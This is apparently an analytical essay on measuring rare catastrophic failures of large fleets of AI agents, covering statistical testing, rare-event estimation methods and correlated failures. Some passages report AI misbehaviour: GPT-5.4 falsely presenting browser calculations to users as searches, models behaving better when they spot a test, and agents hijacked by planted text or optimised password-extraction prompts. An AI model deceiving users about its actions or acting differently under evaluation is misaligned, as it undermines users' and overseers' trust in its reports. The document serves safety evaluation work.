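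These comparisons have limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the IIHS study period, and its cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. There is still strong evidence that Waymo is much safer than human drivers on those roads, and it came from using the cars rather than testing them before release.

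### How agents differ from cars

Agents are easier to test than cars in one important way, because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel without putting anyone on a road. But because agents are so easy to copy, companies also deploy them in fleets of millions, which need much lower failure rates.

Agents are harder to test in other respects. Waymo could learn a lot from three serious crashes because it could compare them with a human rate from police records. There is no similar record of how often human assistants make ruinous payments or destroy files per hour of work. Without one, an operator has to compare the agent's failure rate with an absolute limit, which may be much stricter than "better than a person".

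Agents also lack a stable operational profile, the mix of tasks, inputs and environments that a system meets in real use. Even a small difference from the test inputs can invalidate the evidence from failure-free running. In Ladkin's example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the logs, which show no failures. If a new user's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though nothing else about the inputs has changed. A sentence planted on a web page could also make an agent fail repeatedly, and an attacker would choose the sentence for that purpose.

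Ladkin also points out that testers must detect every failure. A crash that sets off an airbag is fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to detect that an agent has sent confidential information to the wrong person, who may never mention it. If testers recognise only half of all failures, the true upper bound is twice what the rule of three gives.

Finally, the number of people a car crash can harm is limited, while the harm from an agent's mistake has no obvious limit. Suppose one failure in 100 does 1,000 times as much damage as each of the others. Those rare failures account for 91% of the total harm, but a tester who has seen 20 failures has an 82% chance of having missed them entirely. The tester could have a good estimate of the failure rate and still underestimate the average harm per failure by more than a factor of ten.

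### What a model update does to old evidence

Developers keep changing both cars and agents. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that this makes Kalra and Paddock's calculation too pessimistic. When a defect shows up in one car, the developer can fix it in every car, so the failure rate tends to drop after each failure.

Littlewood objects that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record gives no upper limit on how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical software, he considers it conservative to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then.

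If an operator followed this rule and replaced its model every three months, no version could have more than three months of evidence. After three clean months, the bound is three failures per quarter, or 12 a year. This bound again applies to a fleet of any size. With monthly updates, the bound rises to 36 a year, and the operator could never show that it meets a budget of one catastrophe per decade.

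Littlewood's rule may be too strict for a small correction to an approval screen, but it seems reasonable for a new model, since developers cannot list everything that changed in its behaviour. A change in the agent's tools, permissions or instructions can matter as much as a new model.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results, but an assessor may also know something about the design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge.

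An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can justify. The method used by Zhao and colleagues requires only a statement such as 90% confidence that the car has met a stated engineering goal. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

If the test has no failures, the worst case has only two possibilities. Either the failure rate is exactly at the goal, g, or it is just above the limit, p, that the assessor wants to rule out. Each failure-free hour or mile makes the first possibility slightly more likely. If the assessor starts with confidence θ that the car meets the goal and wants to end with confidence c that its rate is below the limit, the required amount of failure-free running is

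n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − g)

For example, raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1, whose natural logarithm is 0.75, compared with 3 in the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, they need 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With 10%, they need 476 million, because the test has to improve a sceptical assessor's odds by a larger factor.

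The same calculation applies to the million-agent fleet. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe per decade and the goal is one per thousand years. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the agents meet the goal, the fleet needs about 7.5 failure-free years. At 10% confidence it needs 52 years, and at 95% it needs none, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

So the argument depends heavily on where the prior confidence comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on relatively simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle. Engineers can check these by conventional methods. A spending limit or a read-only tool could serve the same purpose for an agent. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that an agent with email access will almost never disclose a damaging secret.

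Each failure adds more to the running required under this method than under the classical one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car that has caused 43 deaths would need 79 billion miles to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under the classical method. Their method assumes the worst case, in which cars that meet the goal hardly ever kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

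Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for test runs that are not independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors are unsure what kinds of failure occurred.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Conservative Bayesian inference also offers a compromise between keeping all the old evidence after an update and discarding it. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The last column applies the same calculation to the million-agent fleet, after 7.5 failure-free years and with a limit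 of one catastrophe per decade:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further failure-free years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2 |
| 80% | 170 million | 19 |

The fleet would need two years of driving to make up for even a 1% doubt about a new model, far longer than companies now wait between models. With a 20% doubt, the new car needs more miles than the old one did from the start. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old car met the engineering goal, but has no such direct evidence about the new one, only a belief that it is probably no worse.

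Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an easier case in which the same car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter evidence eventually stopped helping. They left software updates to future work.

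### Less severe failures as a proxy

Driverless Future mainly criticizes the miles argument for treating deaths in isolation. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes will probably be better at avoiding fatal ones too, and minor crashes are common enough to measure quickly. Waymo's record supports this, since the early reduction in injury crashes was a correct sign that serious injuries would also be rarer.

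The improvement varies by type of crash, though. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Relying on a single proxy could have greatly overstated or understated the improvement for a particular type of crash.

For agents, the proxies could be reversible mistakes or dangerous actions that a safeguard blocked. Suppose one lesser failure in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. The million-agent fleet could then have up to 1,000 lesser failures a year and still average no more than one catastrophe per decade. Testers could show that the rate was this low by running 10,000 agents for 110 days, or about 26 million agent-hours, without a lesser failure.

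But the testers also need evidence for the ratio of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, they would have to see 30,000 lesser failures without a catastrophe. At 1,000 a year, the whole fleet would take 30 years to produce that many, exactly as long as testing for catastrophes directly.

A proxy therefore saves time only if the ratio can be estimated from another source, such as data on older, less reliable agents or an understanding of how small mistakes become large ones. Both sources provide weaker evidence for agents than for cars. Fatal and minor crashes often have the same cause, such as late braking, but an agent that rarely makes careless mistakes might still do serious damage when it tries to get around a restriction.

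### Expanding in stages

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. For agents, this could mean starting with a small fleet and expanding it only while it has no catastrophic failures.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 agents for two months and then doubles the fleet every month. Each month from the second onward adds as many agent-hours as all the earlier months combined, so each one without a failure halves the upper bound on the failure rate. The fleet reaches a million agents in the ninth month. By the start of that month, it has accumulated 922 million failure-free agent-hours, and the bound is 3.3 failures per billion agent-hours, or about 29 a year for a million agents.

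This is still far from one per decade, but it greatly reduces the damage if the agents' failure rate is too high. At 4.2 failures per 10 million agent-hours, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the first month. A million agents with that rate, launched at once, would have about 300 catastrophic failures in their first month. With staged growth, the company should expect three in the second month and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one before expanding further.

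Driverless Future points out that a developer can also ground every car as soon as one reveals a serious defect. An operator could switch off a fleet of agents just as quickly, but only if it notices the failure. If the fleet had ten catastrophic failures a day and the operator took a week to recognise the first, about 70 more would occur in that time.

Staged growth has limits too. The first customers may give their agents different work than later customers do, and in nine months the company cannot observe how an agent behaves with two years of stored memory. The company would also have to keep the same model for all nine months, or some of its evidence would be about an agent it no longer runs.

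Driverless Future argues that delaying safe driverless cars also leads to deaths, because people drive themselves in the meantime. This argument also applies to agents that prevent serious harm, but it is much weaker for an agent that mainly saves its owner time.

### Giving up ultra-low claims

Butler and Finelli thought the only options were to accept a reliability requirement that testers can check or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither appealing. In a 2005 article, Ladkin is firmer about claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate: "Best simply to give them up." He accepts that rigorous mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but says these methods can't support such claims either.

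Ladkin put the practical limit of statistical testing at about one failure per 100,000 hours. A million agents accumulate 100,000 hours of running in six minutes, so the limit is much less restrictive for large fleets than for the systems he had in mind. If the whole fleet ran for a year without failure, the upper bound would be 3.4 failures per 10 billion agent-hours, which is below aviation's limit of one per billion hours. But if the true rate were at that upper bound, the fleet would still average about three catastrophes a year.

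Ladkin is right about what a company should claim before release. After a failure-free 30-day test, it can say that its agents probably fail less than 4.2 times per 10 million agent-hours. Without other evidence, that justifies a claim of less than one catastrophe per decade for a fleet of at most 27 agents, not for a million.

To run a million agents, the company would need safeguards that miss at most one in 36,500 of the failures that the test didn't rule out. Testers can check this without waiting for the agents to fail, by staging about 110,000 dangerous actions and confirming that the safeguards stop every one. Staging that many actions is feasible, but the result is only as reliable as the staged actions are similar to the ones that agents will eventually attempt.

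## Estimating failure rates too low to observe in tests

A test with no failures gives little information partly because testers record only whether each run failed, not how close it came to failing. A language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, so testers who can see these probabilities can often work out how likely a harmful output was, even if the model never produced it.

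Measuring a rare failure rate by counting failures takes a very large number of runs, because you need about 100 failures to get the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that means about 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (2026) gives this figure and proposes a more efficient method.

Researchers have tried to learn more from each run by extrapolating from near-failures, by making failures more common and correcting for the increase, and by replaying real conversations with a new model.

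### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a particular bad behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query. If they care about one specific output, they can calculate it exactly from the model's token probabilities. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values, so the method tries to predict how high those values will be in a much larger set of queries:

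1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
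5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line.

Suppose testers measure 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and one query in 100 has at least 1 in a million. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

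| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

With each tenfold increase in queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly produce no bad outputs. If the same line holds, a million queries would produce about 1.3 bad outputs on average, and more than 90% of them would come from the riskiest 1,000 queries.

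To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small sets of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also highlights this result. Across all set sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

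Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be computed in a single pass through the model, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, the average error was only about 1.5-fold. This test excluded any substance for which at least one of 100 sample queries produced a harmful answer at least half the time.

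The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use, and that the line stays straight all the way to the scale of deployment. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. At 100 actions an hour per agent, the million-agent fleet takes 876 billion actions a year, so a forecast based on a million tested actions would have to extend the line by almost six orders of magnitude.

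### When the forecast is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. The ten highest scores in a small test vary by chance from sample to sample, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. The tail may also curve beyond the test data. If it bends upwards, the forecast will be too low, and if it flattens out, the forecast will be too high.

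The most serious error occurs when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately persuasive attempts to extract it, but 0.32% ended with text that a search algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the test scores then describes only the ordinary prompts. A better formula would not help, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry almost no information about the rare ones.

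Schwarzer and Niekum found low forecasts on real prompts as well. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result is more worrying than the one-third of forecasts that were low in the original paper. There, the test and deployment queries came from the same prompt to the same model and were probably much more alike.

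### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without guarding against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets each score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score.

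In the password game, the special training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so the typical error fell almost 8-fold. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced the squared error less than 6-fold. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on rare traps. The special training reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent to do the task better reduced it 15-fold. The special training did better only after both forecasts had received a further statistical correction, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for the task training.

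The experiment on toxic prompts was the only one with natural inputs. In it, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, a modest gain.

This approach is attractive for agents because an operator choosing between two equally safe models should prefer the one whose worst failures can be forecast. But the training requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it can't make a model predictable on kinds of input that nobody has collected. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and their scores were based only on the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before this training and another 8,064 after it. The model leaked the password in 388 replies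 before the training and in none after.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling replaces the model with a modified one that fails often, then corrects for the change. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the only copy of a document. It deletes the document with probability 2 in 100,000 and overwrites it with probability 8 in 100,000. In 500 ordinary runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing neither. They can instead do the following:

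1. Modify the model so that it deletes the document in 10% of runs and overwrites it in 40%.
2. Run the modified model 500 times, which gives about 50 deletions and 200 overwrites.
3. Weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. For a deletion this is 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002, and for an overwrite 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

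In symbols, if p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the original and modified models, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N runs is

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all runs

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly right, provided that the modified model can produce every failure that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the modification makes deletion very common but overwriting even rarer than before:

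| Way of failing | Original model | Good modification | Weight | Bad modification | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Overwriting | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

With the bad modification, 500 runs will produce about 250 deletions and have a 99.5% chance of producing no overwrites. If there are none, the estimate is 2 in 100,000, one-fifth of the true value, and testers can't detect the error from the data. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, one overwrite with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to 160 times the true value. A good modified model therefore has to make every important type of failure more common by about the same factor, including types the testers haven't thought of.

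### Importance sampling for language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the modified model by steering. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it writes. To keep the weights stable, they can mix the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. An automated search picks the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

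They tried this on five small and medium-sized open models with 313 harmful requests. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The check is rough for probabilities that low, because the 10,000 plain samples used for comparison would contain only one failure on average.

The results also show how much a normal test can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

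Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by more than the error in estimating it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 5. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be useless for predicting how often a model will give harmful answers when many people make the same request in their own words.

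*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses much rarer events. Steering requires examples of the bad behaviour, which are hard to obtain if it almost never happens. Iterative Unalignment instead trains the modified model to raise a surrogate, a quantity that tends to increase as the failure becomes more likely. For a failure in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing the delete command. A penalty keeps the modified model close to the original, and training strengthens it when the weights become too uneven.

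The main tests used a fixed prompt and GPT-2 Small, a model with only about 120 million parameters. A "failure" meant that a particular harmless token appeared in the next 10 to 50 tokens. This is far from a real catastrophe, but it let Yang and colleagues calculate the true probabilities to within about 1%. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the compute used for training. For 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples from the trained model were as effective as 92 million ordinary ones.

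The gains were much smaller for events that required three particular tokens, at best 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. These events were also more common, at 1 to 4 in a million. Because the method's advantage grows with rarity, the added complexity may explain only part of the drop. For the most common three-token events, training the modified model took far more compute than it saved.

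Both methods require access to the model's weights, so most outside testers of commercial agents can't use them. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. For example, an agent modified to destroy files should not have access to real files.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting does not require a modified model. Suppose a failure with a probability of 1 in a million requires six successive steps, and one in ten of the runs that reach a step gets past it. Testers start 1,000 runs and keep the roughly 100 that pass the first step. They make ten copies of each from that point, let the copies continue independently, and repeat the process for the remaining steps. They then multiply the six observed fractions to estimate the failure probability. In the ideal case, these 6,000 partial runs give a relative standard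 error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million full runs to match that.

This method should suit agents well, because an operator can save an agent's state and start many copies from it. The stages might be meeting a restriction, searching for a way around it, finding a password and using it. But testers need a score that shows how close a run is to failing. If the score leaves out a route to failure, the method will discard runs on that route.

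Several recent papers try to learn such a score from the model itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to decide which partly written outputs deserve more samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also applies splitting to internal activity, and reports fewer estimates of zero. Its accuracy measure can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently, which makes sense when an underestimate could lead to a catastrophe and an overestimate would only delay a release.

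In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a different technique from statistical physics. It repeatedly alters existing outputs and favours changes that move them towards the rare behaviour. In a lay summary, they report that 8 million generations were enough to study outputs estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. Nobody has independently measured a probability that small. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on events of known probability, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

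In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of the original model with those of a less safe version, measure how often each blend fails, and extrapolate to the original model. Suppose the blend fails in 10% of runs when the less safe model has 60% of the weight, and in 1% when it has 40%. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale gives a failure rate of 0.1% at 20% weight and 0.01% at zero weight, which is the original model.

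On a small model, Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to identify which harmful requests the model would sometimes comply with. Because it uses no weights, it can also handle long, multi-turn tests with a single pass or fail at the end. However, testers have to assume that the line stays straight where they have no data.

### Replaying real use

The methods so far start with prompts that someone has chosen. OpenAI's deployment simulation starts with what people actually asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

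1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Have an automated auditor search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model count how often each known kind occurs. This share is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, make the same count on real conversations and compare.

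The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying to the user about having used a tool.

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI also uses a set of deliberately difficult prompts in release decisions. On the behaviours that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is only slightly better than chance.

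OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome, the simulation did only about as well as the much simpler assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. That assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when an operator most needs a forecast.

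The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the environment perfectly.

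Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better as a result. When asked to pick out evaluations, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but almost all traditional tests.

### The limit on rare failures in replays

Replay is still plain sampling, so it can't find very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. A failure that occurred once in 10 million actions would happen about 88,000 times a year in the million-agent fleet.

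Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the situations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for how often those situations actually occur. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its actions trying to get past an obstacle. Each of those actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophic failure, and each of the others has a 1 in 10 million chance, for an average of 1.1 in a million per action. A million random replays would include about one failure against an obstacle. If half of the replays involved obstacles, there would be about 50, enough for a good estimate of that part of the risk.

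The other half, 500,000 replays of ordinary situations, would probably contain no failures. By the rule of three, that result would show only that the failure rate in those situations is below 6 in a million, a limit more than five times the true overall rate. Concentrating tests on known dangers therefore measures those dangers well but doesn't show that other situations are safe.

### Replaying agents

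An agent's next action can depend on files, websites and other people's replies. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. They gave the imitating model the original record of the session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

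The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent. Another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had all the extra information, the model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that information, the figure was 11.6%.

The record of the original session helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model acts differently, the record contains less information that the imitation can use. Only the end of each session was simulated, so the result is good evidence about an agent's next few steps but weak evidence about what it would do over the following week.

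Outsiders have no access to such records. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public dataset, could partly replace OpenAI's own data for chatbots. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's data. They caution that public data would need separate testing before being used for agents.

### Agents that run for weeks

A failure can be rare because the agent seldom meets a dangerous situation, or because it seldom does the wrong thing in one. Importance sampling addresses only the second cause. Replay provides realistic situations, so an operator could combine it with importance sampling by saving 10,000 snapshots of working agents, including their memories, and estimating how likely each agent's next action is to be catastrophic. At 500 modified runs per snapshot, this would take 5 million runs.

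Suppose the average failure probability across the 10,000 snapshots is 1 in 10 million. The agent might fail one time in ten in a situation that arises once in 100,000 actions. That situation would add 1 in a million to the true failure rate, ten times the estimate, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the snapshots included it. Extrapolating from the highest probabilities in the sample could help if the situation is a more extreme version of others in the sample. If it is a different kind of situation, the forecast will be too low, as it was for Schwarzer and Niekum's passwords.

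Testers need snapshots because they can't usefully apply importance sampling to a whole week of running. The weight of an output is the product of the weights of all its tokens, so small differences between the original and modified models compound. If the original model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the modified model does, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. In practice, the original model gives some tokens a higher probability and others a lower one, but the weights still vary more as outputs get longer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns that also requires a model of how the user responds, but they haven't tested it.

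Keeping each test short solves the problem with the weights but can miss failures that develop over several days. An agent might copy a password into its notes on Monday, share the notes on Wednesday and give a stranger access to a bank account on Friday. A grader that looks at one response at a time, as in OpenAI's simulation, could find nothing wrong on any of those days. Splitting and the blending method of Pernice and Aranguri are more promising for such failures because they can follow a run from beginning to end, but nobody has yet shown that they work on runs lasting days.

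Snapshots also go out of date as an agent's memory grows, and an early estimate will be too low if the hazard rises as the agent runs. A new model that starts from an old snapshot inherits its predecessor's notes, but after a few weeks it would be working from its own. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecast during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability so far as a running measure of how close the model is to failing. For always-on agents, this seems more useful than any single forecast before release, because the operator can keep adding situations that the original test lacked.

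The rates of failures that nobody has defined are even harder to estimate, because extrapolation and importance sampling both require a test that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Of the three approaches, only replay includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their auditor would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is a single success, found in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour. The auditor also relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, which would not work if a model hid its intentions.

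None of these methods can yet confirm that a million agents would cause only one catastrophe per decade. If each agent takes 100 actions an hour, that rate is one catastrophe in 8.8 trillion actions. The rarest events that Yang and colleagues checked against reliable values occurred about once in a billion outputs, almost 9,000 times as often.

An operator could estimate a rate that is easier to measure, which is how often agents attempt catastrophic actions before any safeguard is applied. One attempt per 100,000 agent-hours is one in 10 million actions, a rate that importance sampling has already measured for simple events in a small model. The operator can then stage attempts to measure how many the safeguards miss. The result would cover only the kinds of attempt that testers had defined and the situations in their snapshots, so the operator would still have to reserve part of the failure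 budget for everything else.

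## When many agents fail together

Most of the calculations so far assume that agents fail independently of one another. But the million agents in the example are copies of one product, so whatever makes one fail is likely to make others fail too.

### Why copies are not independent

All copies of an agent share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so if one copy handles an input badly, the others probably will too. The copies also share tools, updates and the company's standing instructions. If a faulty update to a payment tool makes agents pay some bills twice, it affects every owner whose agent uses that tool.

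Agents with unrelated owners can fail together because they read the same content. Thousands of agents may read the same web page or mass email on the same morning, and if an attacker has planted malicious text in it, they are all exposed at once. Agents can also contact each other directly, so one agent's mistake can become part of another's input.

Copies do not always fail together, because a language model varies its output and each agent has its own memory, permissions and work. If 10,000 agents read a planted sentence that succeeds one time in ten, about 1,000 of them will fail. Their failures are still far from independent, because the sentence raises each agent's chance of failing from one in a billion in an average hour to one in ten.

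### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software in nuclear plants, separates the cause from the coupling mechanism that lets it reach several components. For a fleet of agents, the cause might be a planted sentence and the coupling mechanism a news site they all read.

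The beta-factor model is one of the oldest ways to put a number on this. It divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into a shared part, βQ, in which every component in the group fails together, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q. The probability that both of two components fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

An earlier example had two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and agents that each attempt one every 100,000 hours. A million agents running nonstop make 87,600 attempts a year, so even a small β uses up the budget of 0.1 catastrophes a year many times over:

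| β | Both safeguards miss | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 26 |

With β at 10%, the second safeguard makes failure 10 times less likely rather than 1,000 times. Making the safeguards less alike would help more than making each one somewhat better.

Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β, so they score a system's defences, such as separation, diversity and testing, and convert the scores into an estimate. On one scale for hardware, the worst possible scores give a β of 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues raised the maximum to 0.999 for software, because redundant components that run identical software share its faults. Two monitors built on the same model with the same instructions would belong near the top of that range.

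The basic model is crude because the members of a group can fail only one at a time or all together. Shorthill and colleagues use a version in which one component can belong to several groups, each with its own β. Similarly, an agent could belong to one group that uses the same model, another that uses the same email provider, and a third that received the same update.

### Same average, different spread

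The million-agent fleet averages 8.8 catastrophic failures a year, but the failures may not happen separately. If they happened only in events where 10,000 agents fail at once, the same average would mean one event about every 1,140 years (10,000 ÷ 8.76).

| Agents hit by each event | Average failures a year | Average time between events | Chance of a year without failures | Standard deviation of the yearly count |
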